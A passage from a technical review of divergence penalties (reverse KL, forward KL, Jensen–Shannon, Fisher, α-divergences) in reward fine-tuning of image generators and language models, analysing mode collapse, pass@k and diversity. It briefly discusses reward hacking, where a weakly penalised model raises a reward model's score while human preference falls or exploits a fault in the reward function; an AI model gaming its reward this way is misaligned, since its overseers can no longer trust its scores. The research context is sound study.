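Luo and colleagues did not measure training stability. They report only final scores and sample images, with no training curves, gradient norms, diversity scores or repeated runs with different random seeds. Either stable or unstable training could produce a higher final score, and a single run of each kind cannot show how often either would fail.

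Another weakness of the comparison is that equal reward coefficients need not mean equally strong penalties. The KL penalty is in nats, while the pseudo-Huber penalty is a length in the space of scores, and its size depends on c. Multiplying a penalty by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing the reward coefficient by ten, so giving both methods a reward coefficient of 100 does not make their penalties equally strong. Raising the coefficient from 0 to 100 increased PickScore by 0.0007 under KL and by 0.0031 under the score-based penalty with guidance in the reference. One plausible explanation for the smaller gain under KL is that its penalty was simply stronger.

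A fairer test would vary the coefficient for each penalty and compare diversity at equal reward. Luo and colleagues varied the coefficient for the score-based penalty, where values of 1, 10 and 100 gave PickScores of 0.2274, 0.2278 and 0.2304. They tried only coefficients of 0 and 100 for KL at this level of guidance.

Suppose, though, that training with the new penalty really is steadier. The pseudo-Huber distance offers an explanation that has nothing to do with modes. Under KL, the gradient contains the score gap y itself, so a gap 100 times as large pushes 100 times as hard. Under the score-based penalty, y enters the loss through the derivative of d, which is

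y / sqrt(||y||² + c²).

The length of this vector is always below 1. With c = 1, gaps of length 1, 10 and 100 give vectors of length 0.71, 0.995 and 0.99995. A few images with huge score gaps can therefore no longer dominate an update through y alone. The effect resembles gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient above a set length. However, the loss also multiplies the vector by the difference between the generator's estimated score and the score of the noise added in training, and that difference is unbounded.

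Luo and colleagues themselves found the pseudo-Huber distance more robust than the squared distance. Both are score-based, so the difference between them must come from the shape of the distance function d. One could separate the two explanations by applying the same bound to the KL gradient. If training with KL then became equally stable, the large gradients would have been the problem.

### Four penalties on a consistency model

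Shekhar and Zhang (2025), in *ROCM*, made a broader comparison, tuning the penalty strength separately for each divergence. They fine-tuned a consistency model, which is related to a diffusion model but needs only a few steps to generate an image, eight in this case. At each step the model predicts the clean image, and at every step but the last it then adds back fresh noise, in smaller amounts each time. They backpropagated the reward's gradient through all eight steps, using 4,000 prompts, and trained separate models for each of four rewards.

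ImageReward was not one of the training rewards, so it can serve as a held-out measure for all of them. The results below are from 500 validation prompts.

| Penalty | Trained on HPSv2 | Trained on PickScore | Trained on CLIPScore | Trained on Aesthetic Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.298 | 0.163 | 0.039 | 0.186 |
| KL | 0.651 | 0.485 | 0.334 | 0.521 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.498 | 0.513 | 0.225 | 0.478 |
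| Hellinger | 0.610 | 0.472 | 0.444 | 0.531 |
| Fisher | 0.540 | 0.431 | 0.359 | 0.488 |

Every penalty gave better results than no penalty. Among the penalties, KL had the best result for one reward and the worst for none. It also beat Fisher, the score-based penalty in this group, for three of the four rewards. With HPSv2, PickScore and Aesthetic Score as the reward, the gap between no penalty and the weakest penalty was larger than the gap between the weakest penalty and the best. One exception to the pattern is that the model trained on HPSv2 without a penalty had the highest Aesthetic Score of its group. Still, these results don't suggest that KL is unusually bad.

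The tuned penalty strengths were 0.00005 for Fisher, 0.0001 for KL, 0.5 for Hellinger and 2,000 for Jensen–Shannon. The largest is 40 million times the smallest, so penalties based on different divergences may not be comparable even when their coefficients are equal.

Shekhar and Zhang credit stable training to regularisation penalties in general and to gradients that pass through the reward model, which are less noisy than those of PPO. They varied the strength of the KL penalty, beta, but did not compare the stability of different divergences. As beta fell, human preference for the images rose until beta reached 0.0001 and then declined, while the reward model's prediction kept rising. This reward hacking began when the penalty became too weak, with the direction of the KL unchanged.

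*ROCM* cannot say much about that direction anyway, because of how its penalty works. Given the current noisy image, the policy's next noisy image follows a Gaussian with mean μ_1, and the reference model's follows a Gaussian with mean μ_2. Both have the same variance σ² in every direction, which the noise schedule fixes. The log-ratio of the two densities at x is

( ||x − μ_2||² − ||x − μ_1||² ) / (2σ²).

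Now average this over samples from the policy's Gaussian. In n dimensions the average of ||x − μ_1||² is nσ², and the average of ||x − μ_2||² is nσ² + ||μ_1 − μ_2||². The nσ² cancels, leaving

KL = ||μ_1 − μ_2||² / (2σ²).

Exchanging the two Gaussians exchanges μ_1 and μ_2, which changes nothing. At each step, forward and reverse KL are the same number.

The Fisher divergence penalty differs from the KL penalty only in how it weights each step. The scores of the two Gaussians are (μ_1 − x)/σ² and (μ_2 − x)/σ², so they differ by (μ_1 − μ_2)/σ² at every x, and the squared length of that difference is 2/σ² times the KL. The Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon penalties also grow with the distance between the means, but they level off when that distance is large.

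A single Gaussian step has one mode, so none of the four penalties in *ROCM* can seek or cover modes within it. The direction of the KL still matters over a whole run of steps. A true forward KL would average over the reference model's trajectories, including those that lead to images the policy has stopped making. *ROCM* sums all four penalties along the policy's own trajectories, which leaves those out.

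### The charge in later work

Luo, who wrote Diff-Instruct++, later co-wrote a paper with a different diagnosis. *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the integral KL and attributes the collapse to "terminal reward domination". The earlier methods apply the reward only to the clean image but spread the KL penalty over all noise levels. At high noise the modes blur together, so dropping one adds little to the penalty there. The tilted target is the exact optimum only when the reward and the KL apply to the same images, which is not the case in these methods.

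Their appendix gives an example with two modes. The reference model puts half its probability around −2 and half around 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the reward is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. With a penalty strength of 1, the tilted target gives the rewarded mode a probability of e/(1 + e), or 0.73. The optimum of the Diff-Instruct++ objective is instead complete collapse whenever the penalty strength is below about 1.35. In a simulation at strength 1, Diff-Instruct++ put nearly all its samples in the rewarded mode.

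This looks like mode seeking, but the cause is a weak penalty. On clean images, dropping the unrewarded mode would cost log 2, or 0.69 nats, for a gain of 0.5 in expected reward. In this example noise erases the modes so quickly that the integrated cost is only about 0.06. A penalty strength of 1 therefore buys roughly a tenth of the usual protection. (The appendix calls the penalty a "forward KL", although its formula has the generator first, which makes it reverse KL in the usual terms.)

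The remedy from Wu and colleagues still uses reverse KL. They add noise to the tilted target q to obtain q_t, and minimise the integral of w(t) KL(p_t || q_t), where p_t is the generator's distribution with the same noise added. Each term is zero only when p_t and q_t are equal, and if they are equal down to the smallest noise levels, the generator matches q. In the simulation, this method gave the rewarded mode a probability of about 0.73, the correct value. This shows that reverse KL does not always drop modes, though two modes on a line are an easy case.

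For images, the method needs a score for the noisy target, which is the reference model's score plus a correction. To estimate the correction, Wu and colleagues use the reference model to turn each noisy image into several clean ones, taking a few steps for each. They then compute the clean images' rewards and backpropagate the gradient through those steps. Their one-step SDXL model reached a PickScore of 23.5 (on a scale about 100 times that of the earlier table) and an FID of 18.8. When they reduced the penalty strength, PickScore rose from 22.6 to 23.8 and FID worsened from 16.3 to 22.2. Changing the penalty strength within one reverse KL method therefore moved FID by 5.9 points, about two and a half times the gap between the two penalties in *David and Goliath*.

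The earlier FID gap also shrank in Wu and colleagues' own evaluation, where Diff-Instruct++ scored 19.0 and Diff-Instruct\* scored 18.9. They do not say which trained versions they used, so this is not a strict replication, but little of the FID evidence against KL remains. Diff-Instruct\*, the score-based method, kept its lead in PickScore, at 23.1 against 22.4.

In *Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also minimised reverse KL, training four-step generators to match a reward-tilted teacher. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, their model beat earlier few-step methods on all five preference and alignment measures. They attribute the difficulty of training to the auxiliary network, which estimates the generator's score. The generator changes at every update, and the auxiliary network gets only a few updates to catch up, so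 its estimate can be out of date.

Huang and colleagues added a term that makes the predictions of the network used to estimate the generator's gradient agree at neighbouring noise levels. In tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, this raised PickScore from 22.01 to 23.57 and HPSv2 from 0.319 to 0.346. These are final scores, so they do not show whether the runs had fewer spikes. The generator minimised the same reverse KL with and without the extra term, so the gain came from a better estimate of that objective's gradient.

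## The case that reverse KL reduces diversity in language models

For language models, most of the evidence against reverse KL comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program called a verifier checks the policy's answer to each problem, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or by running a database query. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that the usual methods all minimise reverse KL, and that this makes them prone to settling on a single solution. The usual evidence is that pass@1 rises while pass@k falls.

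### What pass@k can show

To estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, researchers sample n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong. The reported score is the average over problems.

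If a model solves a problem with probability s per attempt, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − s)^k, which rises with s for every k. Training therefore cannot raise pass@1 and lower pass@k on the same problem. If average pass@1 rises across a set of problems while average pass@k falls, the model must have become better at some problems and worse at others. Suppose training raises its success rate from 40% to 90% on one problem and lowers it from 5% to 0.1% on another. Average pass@1 doubles from 22.5% to 45%, but average pass@64 falls from 98% to 53%, because the model has almost stopped solving the second problem.

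One likely reason is that the second problem needs a method that the policy stopped using because another method earned more reward on the other problems. Researchers therefore treat a falling pass@k as a sign of lost solution types, but this evidence is indirect. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai et al., 2026) measures the loss directly, using problems with several valid solutions and verifiers that identify which one the model found. Its score is the probability that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions, so a change in accuracy alone does not affect it. Training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with three algorithms on five kinds of task lowered the score in 14 of 15 comparisons. The model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way before training, but only 22 after training with one of the algorithms.

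### Forward KL as rehearsal

Solution types disappear, but this doesn't show that reverse KL is the cause. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed experimental case that it is in *The Choice of Divergence*. They argue that reverse KL speeds up this disappearance by narrowing the policy, and that training without a penalty doesn't prevent it either. Their alternative, DPH-RL, uses forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two.

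Before training, they sample eight answers from the reference model for each problem. A problem is "near-perfect" if at least six of the eight are correct for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, or seven for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They then draw one more answer, and keep the problem in this set only if that answer is correct too. On the remaining problems the policy trains on the reward with no penalty. On near-perfect problems it gets no reward and only learns from stored answers of the reference model. With u = p(a)/p_ref(a) for a stored answer a, the losses are

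forward KL: −log u;

Jensen–Shannon: ½ u log u − ½ (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2).

The first is ordinary supervised training on the stored answers, which Li and colleagues compare to rehearsing old material. Its gradient with respect to an answer's log-probability stays the same size however rare the answer becomes. The gradient of the Jensen–Shannon loss shrinks as u falls, and its size is only about 0.0000066 when u is one in a million. The Jensen–Shannon loss can help the policy keep an answer, but it does little to restore one whose probability is already close to zero.

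In their main experiments, Li and colleagues trained Llama on BIRD, a set of questions that require SQL database queries. Two baselines, GRPO and DAPO, had no KL penalty. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that allows larger increases in a token's probability at each update and skips groups of answers that are all correct or all wrong. A third baseline added a reverse KL penalty of strength 0.01 to the DAPO settings. They tested the models on BIRD, another SQL benchmark called Spider, and six sets of mathematics problems. "Greedy" accuracy, used here in place of pass@1, is the accuracy of a single answer that the model generates by always picking its most probable token.

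| Training | BIRD greedy | BIRD pass@16 | Spider greedy | Spider pass@16 | Mathematics, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.35 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.37 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.63 |
| DAPO settings with reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.45 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 60.98 |
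| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.23 |

Every method raised greedy accuracy on BIRD by at least 16 points and lowered pass@16. Both versions of DPH-RL kept much more of the model's ability on Spider and nearly all of it on mathematics.

### How much of the loss the penalty causes

The two DAPO rows differ only in whether they use the reverse KL penalty. On BIRD, pass@16 fell by 6.0 points without the penalty and by 3.2 points with it, at the same greedy accuracy. On Spider, it fell by 16.5 points without the penalty and by 12.6 points with it. Reverse KL therefore prevented part of the drop on both SQL benchmarks, and on BIRD it did as well as forward KL.

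Only the mathematics results fit the claim that reverse KL makes forgetting worse, with a loss of 7.7 points without the penalty and 11.9 with it. Olympiad, one of the six sets, accounts for about 40% of the difference, and on AIME 2024 the two models differ by two problems out of 30. It is not obvious why a penalty for leaving the reference model should make the policy forget more mathematics.

Li and colleagues also trained directly on mathematics. Llama's average pass@k fell from 55.1 to 51.8 with GRPO, 49.6 with reverse KL and 54.4 with forward KL, so reverse KL looks harmful for this model. With Qwen, every method raised pass@k above the reference model's 65.4. Reverse KL looks neutral here, since it and DAPO both reached 68.0. DPH-RL reached 70.4 with forward KL and 70.7 with Jensen–Shannon.

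The direction of the divergence does not fully explain DPH-RL's better results. The method also excludes problems the model already solves almost perfectly from reward training, and applies the penalty only to those problems. Because the stored answers are all correct, its forward KL loss also teaches the policy to answer correctly. Li and colleagues did not test reverse KL under the same conditions. Their reverse KL baseline also follows the standard GRPO code, in which the gradient of the KL loss is actually a forward KL gradient.

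A better-controlled comparison in the same paper uses α-divergences, a family that runs from reverse KL to forward KL. With the coefficient and the rest of DPH-RL unchanged, three divergences, each closer to forward KL than the last, gave a pass@16 of 69.1, 69.8 and 70.4 on BIRD, and 80.1, 82.5 and 83.6 on Spider. The direction of the divergence seems to matter, but so does the strength of the penalty. Raising the Jensen–Shannon coefficient from 0.01 to 0.2 increased pass@16 on BIRD from 68.1 to 72.4, a gain of 4.3 points, compared with 1.3 points across the three α-divergences.

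The most direct evidence of lost modes comes from a smaller experiment by Li and colleagues. They built a model that writes SQL in five styles and sampled it 32 times per question. After GRPO with reverse KL, most answers were in one style, whereas several styles remained with forward KL. They report no run without a penalty, so the experiment cannot show whether reverse KL caused the collapse or merely failed to stop it.

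Other work suggests the second. The runs in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) lost diversity with the KL coefficient set to zero. When d'Aliberti and colleagues added a KL penalty and strengthened it, the policy kept more solution types but had a lower pass@8. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on coding problems, where the reference model could already solve nearly everything in 64 attempts. The stronger penalty preserved most of that coverage but sharply limited improvement. On mathematics, policies with the penalty lost more coverage than a policy that kept retraining on its own earlier successes, perhaps because keeping a policy close to its starting model cannot protect what it has learned since.

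### The argument from binary rewards

Dymetman gives a theoretical reason to suspect reverse KL when rewards are 0 or 1. Let A be the probability that the reference model answers correctly. The natural goal is what he calls the filtered model, which never gives a wrong answer and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions:

p\*(y) = p_ref(y)/A if y is correct, and 0 otherwise.

The tilted target comes close to this. It multiplies the probability of every correct answer by e^(1/beta) before normalising, so the correct answers keep their relative probabilities, and the total probability of wrong answers shrinks toward zero as beta falls. If A is 0.5 and beta is 0.1, that total is 0.000045.

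However, the filtered model itself cannot be a reverse KL target, because reverse KL is infinite when the policy gives any probability to an answer that has zero probability under the target. A language model always gives wrong answers some probability, so its reverse KL to the filtered model is infinite whether it is right 99.99% of the time or 1% of the time. Forward KL averages only over correct answers and stays finite.

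This does not by itself make a policy collapse, since the tilted target is valid at any positive beta and can be arbitrarily close to the filtered model. Dymetman's argument depends on the policy being unable to represent that target. A language model can easily learn one answer token by token, but giving every correct answer its proper probability requires coordinating choices wherever answers branch, and for some verifiers this is provably impossible. The best policy the model can represent is then the one with the highest penalised reward J, in which the expected reward is the probability of answering correctly. When beta is small, a slight gain in accuracy raises J more than a large loss of variety lowers it.

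For example, suppose the reference model is right half the time and divides that half evenly among 20 correct answers. One policy keeps all 20 but is wrong 5% of the time, and another always repeats a single correct answer. Their reverse KLs from the reference model are 0.49 and 3.69 nats. At beta = 0.1, the penalised reward J is 0.90 for the varied policy and 0.63 for the repetitive one. At beta = 0.01, the repetitive policy scores higher, at 0.963 compared with 0.945. A policy that kept all 20 answers without errors would score 0.993 at this beta, so the repetitive policy scores highest only if the error-free policy is unavailable.

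Dymetman tested the idea on a toy model that generates sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. The verifier accepts the nine sequences whose first and last tokens match, but the policy conditions only on the middle token when generating the last. The trained policy put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222 at beta = 0.2, and 97% on 000 alone at beta = 0.1. The policy with the smallest forward KL was much more varied, but the verifier accepted only 39% of its sequences, hardly more than the reference model's 35%.

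The policy's limits explain only part of this collapse. If the policy is always right, the middle token determines the last token and therefore the first, so at most three sequences are possible. But the policy could have kept 000, 111 and 222 in the reference model's proportions. Gradient ascent instead stopped at a policy that produces only 000, which is equally accurate but has a higher reverse KL from the reference model and therefore a lower J at every beta.

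Dymetman found the same failure in a policy that could represent the target exactly. The policy collapsed at small beta when training started from the reference model, but collapsed much less when it started from a solution for a moderate beta. In these cases the path of training causes the collapse, and with a weak penalty the reward largely determines that path. d'Aliberti and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a solution with a small early lead appears in more samples, so it receives more reinforcement and appears even more often. Dymetman calls his account of collapse a qualitative prediction, not a formal guarantee.

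### Trading precision for coverage

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, aimed for the filtered model directly, using α-divergences. They number the family in the opposite way to Li and colleagues, so that α = 0 is forward KL and α approaches 1 at reverse KL. Their method samples proofs from the policy and gives each one the reward

min( (p\*(y)/p(y))^(1 − α) − 1, 10 ).

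A wrong proof gets a reward of −1. A correct proof gets a higher reward if the policy produces it less often than the filtered model would. If the policy's probability is a hundredth of the filtered model's, the reward is 9 at α = 0.5 but 0.005 at α = 0.999. So near α = 1, all correct proofs get about the same reward, and the method becomes plain reward maximisation.

They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 10,000 problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They then tested it on 200 other problems. Pass@1 measures precision and pass@256 measures coverage. The last column shows the entropy of the lemmas and theorems that the proofs cite, which measures variety more directly.

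| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Entropy of cited results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 55.3 | 86.5 | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 | 2.60 |
| GRPO, KL penalty with beta = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 | 3.94 |
| α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 | 3.90 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 | 3.87 |
| α = 0.75 | 64.8 | 86.5 | 3.68 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 3.47 |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 2.54 |

Moving α towards 1 raised precision by almost ten points and lowered coverage by seven. Kruszewski and colleagues also sorted the test problems by success rate. Under GRPO without a penalty and at α = 0.999, many problems of medium difficulty became easy, while some of the harder ones were no longer solved in 256 attempts. This matches the rise in pass@1 and the fall in pass@256.

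They attribute the loss of diversity to reverse KL, by which they mean the divergence from the target distribution. The penalty KL(p || p_ref) had the opposite effect. GRPO with a strong penalty kept all of the reference model's coverage, and its proofs were slightly more varied than those at α = 0.25. The α = 0.25 model led in pass@256 by 1.5 points, or three problems out of 200. The sharp losses occurred without a penalty, or with α so close to 1 that training was nearly the same as without one.

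α-divergences clearly offer a range of useful compromises. At α = 0.9, the policy's precision was 6.3 points higher than that of GRPO with the strong penalty, and its coverage was only one point lower. Kruszewski and colleagues tried no value of beta between 0 and 0.1 for plain GRPO, so a moderate reverse KL penalty might have done as well. They also do not establish whether the choice of divergence matters because it changes the best reachable policy or because it changes the path of training. A different divergence does not guarantee variety either. A forward KL penalty can also leave the policy concentrated, and *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that a Jensen–Shannon penalty can too, once the best strategy's reward advantage is large enough relative to beta.

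### Signs of instability

None of these studies was designed to measure whether reverse KL makes training unstable. Li and colleagues come closest by plotting pass@8 during training. On BIRD, pass@8 declined gradually under GRPO and oscillated under DAPO, both without a KL penalty. The reverse KL run did well on BIRD and declined gradually on Spider, which is forgetting without a sudden failure. DAPO's looser limit on updates caused the only crash they report, which happened when they trained Llama on mathematics, and they tightened the limit for every method to avoid it.

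In Kruszewski and colleagues' experiments, training without the cap of 10 on the reward was unstable at the mode-covering end, where α was about 0.5 or less, because a rare correct proof could receive an enormous reward.

Two other papers found that a KL penalty stabilized training. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that without the reverse KL term, GRPO's error rose during training on tasks with sparse rewards. That penalty, however, kept the policy close to the version that generated the latest samples, not to a fixed reference model. *UpSkill* (2026) reports that an R1 model's performance often collapsed during training without a KL penalty, and that adding one prevented the collapse.

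A single pair of runs by d'Aliberti and colleagues suggests that a model can lose diversity without its training failing. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on algebra problems with MaxRL, an algorithm that gives correct answers more weight when they are rare. In one run, pass@8 rose from 0.227 to 0.365, then fell to zero and stayed there. The other run also rehearsed stored solutions, and its pass@8 reached 0.744 and held steady. Yet the successful policy also had almost no variety, with two of its correct answers to the same problem differing only 1.7% of the time.

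## The case that the target distribution decides which modes survive

A policy may lose variety because training falls short of the optimum, or because the optimum itself has little variety. GX-Chen and colleagues argue for the second explanation. They find that under common settings, even a perfectly optimised policy would concentrate on a single high-reward region.

GX-Chen and colleagues' argument depends on separating the target from the divergence that measures the distance to it. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) had already treated these as two choices in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*. They describe RLHF as minimising the reverse KL to a target that the KL penalty implicitly creates, and an earlier method, generative distributional control, as minimising the forward KL to an explicit target. GX-Chen and colleagues add an analysis of the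 implicit target's shape.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues argued in an October 2025 preprint that mode coverage depends mainly on penalty strength, rewards and reference probabilities, and not on the type of KL. The published version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), is more cautious and says that the penalty determines both the shape of the target and the divergence that training implicitly minimises. It still claims that weak penalties and equal verifiable rewards tend to produce concentrated targets under either direction of KL.

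### The odds between two outputs

The tilted target q gives an output x the probability p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/beta) / Z. In the ratio of two such probabilities, Z cancels. Taking logarithms gives

log [q(x)/q(y)] = log [p_ref(x)/p_ref(y)] + [r(x) − r(y)]/beta.

Two rewards and two reference probabilities are therefore enough to calculate how much more often a perfectly trained policy would produce x than y.

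If two outputs have equal reference probabilities, the ratio of their target probabilities is e raised to the reward gap divided by beta. In GX-Chen and colleagues' example, the gap is 0.1 and beta is 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used. The higher-reward output is then e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43, times as probable as the other. At beta = 0.01 the factor is about 22,000, and at beta = 0.1 it is 2.7. For the two outputs to stay within a factor of ten of each other, the reward gap must be below 2.3 times beta, or 0.0023 when beta is 0.001. A learned reward model will seldom score two equally good outputs that closely, so with a weak penalty the target keeps only the one that happens to score slightly higher.

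This kind of collapse can happen without mode seeking. A policy that matches the target exactly has zero KL divergence from it in both directions, but it has still lost the second output.

Reward and reference probability can also pull in opposite directions. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a policy over 100 tokens with two high-reward modes. The first had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of about −4.05 under the reference model. The second had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of about −5.95, so the reference model produced it about a seventh as often. The two are equally probable under the target when

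beta = (1 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.132.

| beta | Probability of the second mode relative to the first |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | about 11 billion |

In the simulation, the trained policy's preference switched from one mode to the other between beta = 0.15 and beta = 0.10, as the formula predicts. The policy started out uniform, so it sampled both modes from the beginning. A language model that starts as a copy of its reference model may not sample both modes early in training.

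Choosing a large beta, as the table might suggest, also leaves more probability on low-reward outputs. In another simulation, GX-Chen and colleagues found that a stronger penalty improved coverage of the good answers, though not perfectly, and made bad answers more common.

### Correct answers with equal rewards

When two outputs have the same reward, the second term of the formula is zero at every beta, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same under the target as under the reference model. With verifiable rewards, every correct answer gets a reward of 1. If the reference model produces one correct answer 99 times as often as another, so does the optimal policy, and lowering beta doesn't change that ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a cause of collapse because they call a solution multimodal only if all high-reward outputs have high probability.

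But if mode collapse means losing kinds of output that the model could produce before, this target has not collapsed. Let A be the probability that the reference model solves a given problem. Dymetman shows that the target solves it with probability

mu = A e^(1/beta) / (1 − A + A e^(1/beta)),

which is always at least A. Every correct answer becomes more probable, in unchanged proportions. If a policy matched this target on every problem, its pass@k could not fall for any k, and two of its correct answers would differ as often as before.

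This is a serious difficulty for the target-based explanation of the language model results, where pass@k and the variety of correct answers often fell. Something else must have caused these declines. Many of the runs had no KL penalty, and without one there is no unique optimum. In the others, the policy either failed to reach its target on the training problems or generalised badly to the test problems.

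Dymetman also recommends thinking in terms of mu instead of beta, because the same beta means different things for different models. The target is right 90% of the time at a beta of 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time, and at a beta of 0.45 if the reference model is right half of the time. On very hard problems, the target can be far from anything training will find. If the reference model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, the target at beta = 0.1 solves it 18% of the time, but a typical run would never sample a correct answer to reinforce.

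### The optimum under a forward KL penalty

One might expect a forward KL penalty to preserve more modes. The objective is then E_p[r(x)] − beta KL(p_ref || p), and the terms that depend on the policy are

sum of p(x) r(x) + beta × sum of p_ref(x) log p(x).

The probabilities must sum to one, which calls for a Lagrange multiplier Λ. Setting the derivative with respect to p(x) to zero gives r(x) + beta p_ref(x)/p(x) = Λ, and hence

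p(x) = beta p_ref(x) / (Λ − r(x)).

Λ is larger than the highest reward, and only one such value makes the probabilities sum to one. As with reverse KL, outputs with equal rewards keep their reference proportions. The earlier example of three outputs, with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, shows how the two optima differ when rewards are unequal.

| beta | Penalty | A | B | C |
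|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reverse KL | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| 1 | Forward KL | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | Reverse KL | 0.0002 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | Forward KL | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | Reverse KL | 2 × 10^−43 | 6 × 10^−9 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | Forward KL | 0.006 | 0.015 | 0.98 |

At beta = 0.1, forward KL preserves A much better than reverse KL does but also gives C a larger share. At beta = 0.01, both optima concentrate on C.

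They are not equally concentrated, though. No denominator in the formula is smaller than Λ minus the highest reward, and the probabilities sum to 1, so that difference is at most beta. Every output therefore keeps at least beta/(beta + gap) of its reference probability, where the gap is how far its reward falls short of the highest. With a gap of 0.1 and beta = 0.001, that fraction is 1/101. If two outputs are equally common under the reference model, the one with the lower reward has a probability of about 0.5% under forward KL, compared with one part in 10^43 under reverse KL. An output with a probability of 0.5% still turns up in a few hundred samples, so the preprint understated how much the type of KL matters.

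Unlike reverse KL, forward KL also barely penalizes outputs that the reference model never produces, and GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum can shift to such outputs when their rewards are higher. Suppose that everything the reference model normally produces earns a reward of 0, while an output with a reference probability of 10^−12 earns 1. At beta = 0.1, this output has a probability of about 90% at the forward KL optimum and about 2 × 10^−8 at the reverse KL optimum. If the output earns its reward by exploiting a fault in the reward function, the forward KL penalty has failed to prevent the exploit.

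The path to the optimum is also different from what the name suggests. With one softmax score for each output, gradient ascent on the forward-KL-penalised objective changes the score of output i in proportion to

p_i [r_i − E_p[r]] + beta (p_ref,i − p_i).

Fitting the policy to a fixed target h by forward KL would change an output's score by h_i − p_i. This raises the score of any output that the policy underproduces, however rare it has become. Here only the second term has this effect, and it pulls the policy towards the reference model, not towards high-reward outputs. The reward term is multiplied by p_i, so it vanishes for outputs that the policy has stopped producing. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed h gives this gradient, apart from trivial cases such as a constant reward. Fitting the tilted target by forward KL would mean supervised training on samples from that target.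 Those samples are generally intractable to draw, but methods such as RAFT, which train a model on its own best-scoring outputs, can be seen as an approximation.

### How large a gap eliminates a strategy

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* gives thresholds for this concentration. It groups a model's solutions into strategies and treats each strategy as having a fixed reward. Let Δ be the gap between the best reward and the second best, and let v be the best strategy's probability under the reference model. The best strategy has a probability of at least 1 − ε at the optimum if

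reverse KL: Δ/beta ≥ log[ (1 − v)(1 − ε) / (v ε) ];

forward KL: Δ/beta ≥ (1 − v)/ε.

With v = 0.5, the best strategy reaches 99% probability under reverse KL once the gap is 4.6 times beta, and 99.99% at 9.2 times. Under forward KL, the multiples are 50 and 5,000. Near-total concentration therefore requires a much larger gap under forward KL at the same beta, but at beta = 0.001 a gap of 0.05 is enough to give the best strategy 99% under either penalty. Solving the paper's equation for the Jensen–Shannon optimum with two equally common strategies gives multiples of 1.8 and 4.1, lower than under either KL penalty.

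These thresholds assume that training moves probability between strategies without changing how often each one succeeds. Suppose two methods are equally common, and one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 60%. If those rates are fixed, the optimum under reverse KL at beta = 0.01 favours the first by a factor of e^30, or about 10^13. The tilted target over individual answers also removes the wrong attempts within each method, so it favours the first by a factor of only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. A strategy is therefore at risk mainly when training lowers its probability faster than it raises its success rate.

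The same paper reports training runs in which accuracy rose for a while and then fell abruptly. This happened with GRPO, two of its variants, and GRPO plus a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty. By one measure, the sampled solutions' gradients became more similar before accuracy fell, which suggests that strategies were merging. The paper's remedy is to prompt the model with four solution methods per problem and penalise uneven growth among them. With this remedy, Qwen3-4B reached 56.7% on the AIME 2026 mathematics problems, compared with 43.3% for GRPO with or without the KL penalty. The prompts alone brought no improvement on this test.

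This is direct evidence that losing modes can lead to a sudden fall in accuracy. It does not show that reverse KL is the cause, because accuracy also fell suddenly in runs without any penalty.

### Changing the reward to change the target

If the target distribution is the problem, one solution is to change it. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), which adjusts the rewards in each batch before an otherwise ordinary update.

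The algorithm first selects the outputs whose reward reaches a threshold τ. Among these good outputs, it picks the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z. It leaves all rewards below the threshold unchanged, and replaces the reward of each good output y with

r'(y) = r(z) + beta [log p_ref(z) − log p_ref(y)].

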